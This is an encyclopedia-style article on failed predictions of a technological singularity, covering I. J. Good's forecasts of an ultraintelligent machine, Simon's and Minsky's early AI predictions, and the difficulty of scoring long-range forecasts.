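# Failed predictions of an imminent technological singularity

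## What a singularity forecast claims and how it can fail

A technological singularity is a point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or direct. The word comes from mathematics and physics. In the 1950s John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, used it in conversation for a point in history that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) tied it to the creation of superhuman intelligence. Without that, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches". Scientists and futurists have predicted dates for the singularity since about 1960, and many of those dates have passed.

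The argument for a runaway goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. In a 1965 article, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a still better one, and so on. Good called this runaway an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

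Writers use "singularity" for several ideas besides Good's runaway. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses. The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results, and the very strict sense means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers used the word for the case in between, an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything becomes infinite. David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of the idea, describes much the same sequence of accelerating growth, explosion and a break in human history, so the two sides are arguing about the same thing.

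Whether a forecast comes true can depend on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and, in 1909, expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was bound to be wrong in the strict sense, though somebody could probably argue that he was right in the loose one.

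There is an argument for the strict sense. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work, and that machines as capable as human engineers take over this work. After the first doubling, the machines think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He notes that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but machines could still become far faster than people before they reached a limit. He also treats speed and intelligence as logically separate, since a machine could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse.

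### Two claims in one forecast

A singularity forecast claims that a machine of a certain ability will exist by a certain date and that runaway progress will then follow. Forecasters often make these claims together, but the two need different evidence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treated them separately in *Intelligence explosion*, asking first whether there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and then whether vastly superhuman AI would follow from it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, points out that the first claim could come true without the second, with AI systems overtaking people gradually, one capability after another.

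The probabilities of the two steps also multiply. Someone who thinks the machine has a 60% chance of arriving by some year, and that an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance of promptly following if it does, should give the whole forecast only a 30% chance.

The first claim needs a standard of ability, usually human-level AI, which means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work people do. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, means nearly the same. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied AI forecasts for a philanthropic funder, suggested a checkable version. The machine must be able to do 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, each at least as well as the median person paid to do it. It may need no more than six months of training for each, and may cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that person.

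Changing the numbers in the threshold changes the forecast date. A forecaster interested in jobs might require machines to do 70% of occupations at the same cost as human workers. One interested in people losing control of AI might consider only a handful of jobs, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost. Muehlhauser complained that forecasters are rarely this precise, so two who name different years may not disagree. He also noted that by the time a machine passes such a threshold in the last few occupations, it will probably be vastly superhuman in many of the others, so nobody should expect a machine that is merely human-level in all of them.

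Good's ultraintelligent machine is a much higher bar than this. Chalmers filled the gap between the two with a chain of three premises:

1. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

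He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also made every step conditional on the absence of what he called defeaters: disasters, a lack of inclination to build such machines, or active efforts to prevent them. The argument is so cautious that the lack of a singularity so far doesn't count against it, but it also isn't much of a forecast. The people whose predicted dates have failed made bolder claims.

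Current forecasts have the same structure. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists three beliefs common among people working on AI and its safety: that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. He observes that each belief combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed. A forecaster can be right about the direction and badly wrong about the speed.

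### Event, date and confidence

A dated forecast specifies an event and a date or range of dates. Ideally, it also includes a degree of confidence. The forecast is open until its last date has passed, after which it is closed. Good's forecast, which covered the twentieth century, closed at the end of 2000. Vinge's, which runs from 2005 to 2030, is still open, so it can't yet be counted as a failure.

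One standard for how clearly a forecast must define its event is the clairvoyance test, under which a clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to answer the question without first asking what the words mean. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) used this standard in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, which scored forecasts that experts and non-experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and national borders. They admit to falling short of it themselves, for instance over what makes a country a formally declared nuclear power. The term "ultraintelligent machine" is much further from meeting the standard.

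How much a missed forecast counts against a forecaster depends on how confident they were. A forecaster who says "more probable than not" and means 55% should expect to miss 45 times in a hundred. If the same words mean 95%, misses should happen only 5 times in a hundred, so a miss is stronger evidence that the forecaster was overconfident.

A singularity forecast can fail because the event never happens, because it happens late, or because the wording is too vague for anyone to judge. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The anonymous Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) fairly lists that forecast as closed and falsified, but the computer Deep Blue did beat the world champion in 1997, about thirty years late. When a deadline passes, no one can yet tell whether the event will come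 late or never, even though a late arrival would mean that the forecaster was right about what machines could do. Wording that once seemed clear can also become vague later, when people change their minds about what counts as intelligence.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, but mostly found reasons why it is hard to tell. The few systematic reviews of old forecasts he found all had serious limitations. He considered scoring a collection of forecasts himself but decided the results would not be worth the effort. His employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, then commissioned a new review from researchers who had already done a large one. The new review treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced odd verdicts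 in many cases, and Open Philanthropy warned against drawing major conclusions from it.

Vagueness was the first obstacle to scoring old forecasts. Some are easy to check, such as a 1972 prediction that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. A generous scorer in 2000 could have marked the forecast correct because of Deep Blue. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. Because the internet spread slowly, the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions.

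A forecaster can fix vague wording by naming judges in advance and predicting their verdict. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did this with a question on whether either of two groups would show by the end of 2018 that a new kind of nuclear reaction gave off excess heat. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would settle the question if they disagreed. This method takes a lot of work, though, and a forecast about a machine thirty years away needs judges who will still be around and willing to answer.

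Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The reviewers found two sources of city populations, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess.

Most old forecasters also left out their confidence or expressed it with words like "possibly" and "likely". A person who gets half of a set of forecasts right has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were. A prediction that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, for example, may be easy to get right. Comparing the forecasters with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight extension of the trend, would help, but that comparison is often unavailable.

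Muehlhauser also worried that a score might teach little even if someone could compute it. Forecasters had weak reasons to try hard, since as far as he could tell, no one connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. Few studies could separate the effect of a forecasting method from other factors. Old forecasts may also differ in kind from the ones people want to judge today.

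His colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried again in 2022 with narrower material, the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the research firm he worked with assigned each of these the average horizon of its author's dated predictions. His tables cover 458 predictions with horizons of thirty years or more. Only 25 concerned what technology could do, were hard to foresee at the time, and had a definite date. The scorers marked 11 of these correct, 7 incorrect and 7 ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky called the overall record fine but admitted that he had no clear benchmark for "fine". Dan Luu, who scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, reached a much more negative conclusion.

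Expertise can still improve some long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead, though not at predicting border changes. But the researchers had deliberately picked topics that change slowly and have a history to learn from. There has never been a singularity, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from.

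### What a miss counts against

If a clear, dated forecast proves wrong, that may be evidence against the forecaster's guess, the timing model, or the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow.

A date given without an argument is a guess, and when it fails we learn mainly about the person who made it. More forecasts may be guesses than appear to be. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster of human-level AI explained enough of their reasoning for others to find where they disagreed. When he persuaded someone to change their mind about one part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that people's dates were not based on the reasons they gave, and acknowledged that the same might be true of his own.

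Other dates are derived from a timing model, the reasoning that turns evidence into a year. In the most common one, the forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain does and projects the falling price of computing to find the year when that much will be affordable. If the predicted machine has not appeared by then, the estimate for the brain may have been too low, prices may not have fallen as expected, or cheap computing may not be enough without the right software. Prices are easy to check, but the brain estimate is not, since published figures differ by many orders of magnitude. Chalmers blamed the software. The miss also counts against other forecasters who relied on the same faulty assumption, but it is little evidence against one who reached a similar date by another method.

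The explosion is harder to test than either. Good claimed that an explosion will follow if an ultraintelligent machine is built. He could have been wrong by a century about when the machine would arrive and still right about what it would do. A year without the machine is therefore no evidence for or against the explosion. Only a machine that exists without setting one off would count against his claim. Some forecasters now date the explosion itself. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that one will start in 2027. If 2027 ends with AI systems doing most AI research and progress no faster than before, that will be evidence against the explosion claim, unlike the older missed predictions.

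Sceptics often skip these distinctions and reason from the record as a whole. They argue that earlier singularity forecasts failed, so the current ones will probably fail too. In a companion study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) reports encountering the view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and are therefore probably doing so again. The economist John Quiggin (2026) expresses the same argument in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

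The forecasts examined below were chosen because they were influential, gave a date, and can be traced to an original text. The last condition matters because famous forecasts get distorted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists it among his failures. Choosing forecasts by influence may also bias the sample. Katja Grace, who has collected AI forecasts for the research group AI Impacts, worries that people publish forecasts with short timelines more readily than those with long ones. If so, well-known forecasts will tend to give early dates, and their failure rate will overstate how often AI forecasts fail in general.

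## I. J. Good's dates for the ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1970

Between 1959 and 1970, Good made at least four forecasts of when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, most famously in 1965. All four have expired, the last at the end of 2004, and nobody had built such a machine by then.

### The four forecasts

In late 1958 IBM brought Good in for a few weeks to evaluate the Perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had modelled loosely on nerve cells. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That is 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date. He had little evidence for this estimate. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. In experiments, a Perceptron could apparently tell shapes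 on the left of its field of view from shapes on the right and, according to a rumour, squares from circles.

Good gave reasons both for and against expecting the machine soon. The human cortex has about five billion neurons (his figure), and evolution took a very long time to produce it. But he also argued that evolution is blind and wasteful, that electronic parts would soon be small, cheap and far faster than neurons, and that ordinary computer programs had already had some success at imitating intelligence. None of these reasons explains why the estimate should be 20 years rather than 10 or 60.

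The guess also applied only if someone built the brain within the next 100 years, which Good called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he meant 60%, and his range covered about two-thirds of the possibilities, leaving one-sixth for dates after 1989. He would then have given the brain a five-sixths of 60%, or 50%, chance of being built by 1989, so the miss counts little against him.

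Good made a bolder guess in a 1962 chapter, which Muehlhauser quotes. He guessed that machines would set off an "explosive development in science" in 1978, with no margin of error for the year, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars. That is about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

Good's best-known forecast, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is more cautious. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He had drafted the paper by April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so the forecast allowed more than 36 years. Someone who expected the machine in either 1978 or 1999 could have agreed with it. Good discusses at length how to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred, which he needed for his theory of memory, but he offered the forecast simply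 as his opinion.

Another passage suggests that Good had already given up on 1978. He thought that until the machine existed, people and computers working closely together would perhaps do the best intellectual work, and that by "say 1980" their feats were likely to attract large grants for further development. If he thought funders would still need encouragement in 1980, he can't have expected the explosion two years earlier.

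Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected the machine "within a few decades". Muehlhauser found a more exact estimate in the same paper, "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004.

| Year of forecast | Event | Good's estimate | Calendar years | Central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972–1989 | 1979 | 20 |
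| 1962 | Machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not in the twentieth century | By the end of 2000 | None given | – |
| 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 1984–2004 | 1994 | 24 |

### How fast the date moved

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date for the ultraintelligent machine moved from 1979 to 1994, so his expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

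Good moved his date a year earlier between 1959 and 1962, then postponed it by 16 years between 1962 and 1970. Three dates are too few to establish a trend, especially as the event he predicted changed slightly each time. The 1959 and 1970 ranges also overlap, from 1984 to 1989, so the later forecast does not flatly contradict the earlier one.

If a machine could have arrived in the 1960s and didn't, a forecaster should rule out those years and move the central date back. If we treat Good's factor of 1.5 as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, which matches the two-thirds reading above, the 1959 forecast gives only about a 7% chance of success in the first 11 years. Ruling those years out moves the central date by less than a year. The other 14 years of slippage must have another cause. Good may have learned that the problem was harder than it looked, or he may have just guessed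 again.

Good's expectations for hardware slipped too. In 1959 he thought electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. Since a neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, this implied roughly a billion pulses a second by 1969. According to the IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he predicted in 1962 that machines would reach ten billion pulses a second by 1978, and that a million such units might be enough to model the cortex. In the 1965 paper he expected only one billion by 1980, though he thought large computers would "surely" reach that speed. The Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million cycles a second.

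The 1962 figures come close to a timing model. A million units, each producing ten billion pulses a second, would produce 10¹⁶ pulses a second. Five billion neurons, each firing at most a thousand times a second, produce at most 5 × 10¹², so the machine would have had about 2,000 times the brain's raw activity. On paper, that left plenty of room for error, but a pulse count doesn't show how to connect the units, which Good knew was the hard part.

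### From the lizard to the baby Newton

In a passage from his 1962 chapter that Muehlhauser quotes, Good observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the "latent intelligence of a small lizard". He attributed a lizard's inability to play draughts to its small brain.

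The remaining steps would mostly require money. With the lizard's design in hand, engineers could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would produce the baby Newton, because a genius's brain differs far less from an ordinary person's than either does from a lizard's. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

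The argument depends on treating evolutionary time as a measure of engineering difficulty, which is doubtful. Evolution wasn't directed toward producing mathematicians, so the millions of years lizards took to evolve don't show how long an engineer would need. Engineers also developed machine abilities in a different order. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without anything like a lizard's general ability to look after itself. Even if Good was right about the order, his argument ranks the steps by difficulty without estimating how long each would take, and he offers 1978 as a guess "for what it is worth".

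### Why Good expected a neural network

In 1959, Good argued that intelligence could be built within 20 years even though nobody understood it, partly because engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding how it worked. The Perceptron was one attempt at this. In an interview with the statistician David Banks, published as Banks (1996), *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, Good recalled that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had prompted him to write the 1965 paper.

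Hebb proposed that a concept corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that have become linked by firing together, so that activity in some of them tends to set off the rest. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies. These could be active below the level of conscious thought, and could help trigger a full assembly or leave a trace after it died down.

Each neuron could belong to many assemblies. Good compared this with a method of indexing documents on punched cards. A librarian assigns each index term a few hole positions at random, then punches each document's card at the positions for all its terms. The cards can handle far more terms than they have positions, though searches occasionally produce false matches. A brain that worked like this could hold many more concepts than one that reserved a neuron for each.

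Good used the theory to explain how a machine could master language. He proposed that the meaning of a statement is stored in the subassemblies it leaves active, while the exact wording fades. This saves storage. If people can express every proposition in 100 ways, a brain that linked sentences would need 10,000 links (100 × 100) for each link between meanings. Good believed that an artificial neural network could learn meanings as a child does, through reward and correction, so its designers wouldn't have to solve every problem in semantics first.

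Good sketched an "ultraparallel" design, with a vast number of units working at once. To avoid the wiring, he suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to about the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning. The radios came to nothing, but Good guessed the kind of machine much better than the date, since large neural networks running on highly parallel hardware did become the dominant approach to AI.

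### The explosion as a separate claim

The idea that machines might build better machines predates Good's forecasts. A timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann described a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become explosive. Good used similar language ten years later, when he wrote that an explosion would "clearly" follow once there was a good enough machine, which he suggested might cost $100 million.

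In 1965, Good wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that it would be the last invention people need make, because it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the machine, so nearly all his doubt was about whether the machine would arrive in time. No one built it by 2000, so his claim about the explosion went untested.

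Good's ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better than people at designing machines, but that doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better designers might produce smaller and slower gains, and the explosion would die out. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong because he didn't argue for it.

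The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. Building a human-level machine would test that claim, even if it didn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

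One part of Good's 1959 prediction has already failed. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near the "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many superb ones. He hoped that work on ordinary computer programs would slow this transition and give people time to adapt. But neural networks became useful at a much lower level. By the time Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* described their uses, they were recognising speech and handwriting and helping to decide who got credit, and there was no sign of an explosion. This counts against the sudden jump Good expected, though an explosion could still start from a more capable machine.

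### What Good said later

In the 1970 paper, Good was already arguing that the date mattered less than the stakes. In the passage lukeprog quotes, he argued that even a small chance of an early machine was worth taking seriously because the consequences would be so large. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for that purpose. In 1982 he was still considering whether to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy.

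The closest thing to a later comment by Good on his dates is second-hand. In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Arthur C. Clarke had Good and Marvin Minsky discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains. According to the IEEE Computer Society biography, Good later wished Clarke had said the 1990s. That would fit his 1970 estimate, but a biographer's aside about a novel is weak evidence.

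Good later changed his mind about the outcome. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, with two years left on the forecast in that paper, he wrote a short third-person autobiography to go with an award. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings. Pendleton remembered this as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion, but in the lines Barrat quotes, Good doesn't retract the idea and still expects the machines to take over.

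## Simon, Minsky and the founders of AI, 1957 to 1970

While Good was guessing at dates for his ultraintelligent machine, some of the people writing AI programs made their own forecasts. Most were about what machines would be able to do and did not include runaway growth in machine intelligence. The exception is the disputed remark that *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970.

### Four predictions for 1967

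On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

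Simon and Newell thought they had discovered that people solve problems no known procedure can handle by using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search to the promising options. With J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that used heuristics to find proofs in symbolic logic, and they concluded that computers could have intuition and insight too. They also cited a program that distinguished the letters O and A, another that designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois whose music a competent judge had found interesting. But they warned that successful examples were "still very few" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

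The deadline for all four predictions passed in November 1967. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction thirty years late, and the theorem prediction was late by about as much. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. It's debatable whether that result was important enough to count, but AI systems have since proved some that certainly are.

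Psychologists did not widely accept the computer as a model of the mind until the late 1970s, when personal computers reached their laboratories, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a computer in 1969 but had run no simulations of thinking on it. Simon's music prediction is hard to score because he didn't specify which critics had to approve, or how many.

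In the talk, Simon also made the broader claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This is the closest he came to forecasting human-level AI in 1957, but he gave no date, so the claim can't be scored.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without defining the words. Simon and Newell replied that they used the words in exactly the sense that applies to people. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman also jokingly offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. The joke has some merit, because a single success permanently refutes a prediction of "never", whereas something predicted "within ten years" can still happen after forty.

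### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser thinks Simon's meaning is less clear, because Simon also said in the same passage that he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs.

Comparative advantage depends on what each worker is relatively good at. Suppose a machine can write ten reports in the time a person writes one, but can move only twice as much earth. Although the machine is better at both tasks, it makes sense for it to write the reports and for the person to move the earth. Simon thought people would keep work of this kind, such as operating machinery on rough ground, along with some unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face services. He expected them to do less of an organisation's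 daily work and more of the upkeep of the system that did it.

This context makes Simon's forecast about jobs much milder, but it doesn't soften his claim about what machines would be able to do. He introduced the famous sentence with the word "technologically", and people can have a comparative advantage in some work even if machines are better at everything. His forecast of what machines could do had a deadline of 1980, and it was wrong. It was not a forecast of a singularity, though, since Simon was describing an economy in which people still drive bulldozers.

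### What Minsky published

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016 without seeing it happen, but the word "may" makes this hard to count as a failed prediction. He was much firmer in a 1967 book, writing that he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

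If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for the second forecast fell between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or understand a children's story. Minsky was wrong, even allowing for the vagueness of "few compartments" and "substantially".

Minsky also thought intelligence might need little hardware. In a 1961 panel discussion, he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. He also bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

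### The quotation in *Life*

In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute for readers of *Life*. He quoted Minsky as expecting that in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978, a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, with a timetable of about a year. Darrach wrote that other researchers found Minsky's dates somewhat wishful, and that many estimated 15 years instead, but that all agreed such a machine would come.

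Darrach's account is hard to trust. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey. He claimed that with the right equipment it could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also described watching Shakey search several rooms and push a ramp into place to reach a block. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his team had been switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

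McCorduck and Crevier both report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal when the article came out. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". He recalled that he and John McCarthy, another founder of AI, had agreed at the time that, with hard work, building an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years.

The early denial is better evidence than the later recollection. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range is from 1981, and such a wide range fits badly with Minsky's 1967 conviction that a generation would be enough. But a generation is much longer than three to eight years, and it would be odd for Minsky to have cut his estimate so sharply in three years.

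Minsky may have said something similar without meaning it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised using one only if Minsky repeated it three times. Raphael's testimony doesn't settle the matter, since he was describing events at Stanford and Minsky worked at MIT. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, so it's unclear whether Minsky was denying the dates, the runaway improvement or the whole remark.

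The forecast, as printed, had a deadline of 1978 and was wrong, but it shouldn't count against Minsky because he may not have made it. His 1967 forecast, which he certainly wrote, was also wrong.

### How much of the field agreed

Others shared Simon and Minsky's optimism. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But Claude Shannon, who had organised the field's founding conference with Minsky, McCarthy and Nathaniel Rochester, wrote the same year that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less motivation to write about it.

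The best evidence about the wider field is a 1972 poll reported in Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% (about 18 people) expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, or by 1992, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years (percentages are rounded). No computer had reached that level across the board by 2022, so the largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years.

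AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives little information about the poll's method and that he may not have run the poll himself. The respondents apparently weren't asked how confident they were. The poll came 15 years after Simon's talk, when some early hopes had already failed, so it can't show what researchers believed in 1957. It does show that by 1972 researchers were far from agreeing on "give us 15 years", which Darrach had described as the consensus.

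### Why small successes misled them

The early optimism was easier to justify at the time than it looks now. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. They had a record of turning hard problems into simple models and improving them. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people, so it was natural to assume that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would be easier still for computers.

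That assumption was wrong, and the methods that worked on small problems often failed on larger ones. In chess, for example, if a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion. A program can use heuristics to discard unpromising moves, but it may then discard the best one. Draughts is much easier because captures are compulsory and the pieces block each other, so a program could follow some lines as far as twenty moves. Success at draughts was therefore weak evidence of how soon a computer would master chess.

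Machine translation had a similar problem. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced words one at a time. But many words have several meanings, and choosing the right one can require understanding the whole passage. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel observed that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the "few" remaining were very hard.

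Bar-Hillel called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy. People assume that an early success is the first step toward the goal without knowing whether the same method can get them the rest of the way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first man to climb a tree had made tangible progress toward flying to the moon. A small success is weak evidence that the goal is close, but that doesn't mean the goal is impossible or even far away.

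### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared Simon's predictions, two years before their deadline, with the results so far. He found that early success had been followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation, and that pattern recognition had been hard from the start. Simon and Newell's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Dreyfus also traced another program's geometry proof, which an admirer had praised as new, back to Pappus, around AD 300.

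Dreyfus also offered an explanation based on how people play chess. A player first notices that part of the board looks promising, then works through possible moves. He called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He thought digital computers could count out but could not zero in, because that depends on a vague awareness of the whole board. Similarly, he argued that people can leave a word's meaning partly open until the context settles it, while a computer had to make everything explicit. He concluded that computers would do well at simple formal tasks, make limited progress in chess and Go, and fail at ordinary language. He thought they were near their limit, and that going beyond it would require machines that weren't digital.

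Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that a chess program had since beaten Dreyfus. He also accused Dreyfus of treating difficulties that Simon and Newell had openly reported in particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, a question Dreyfus had ignored.

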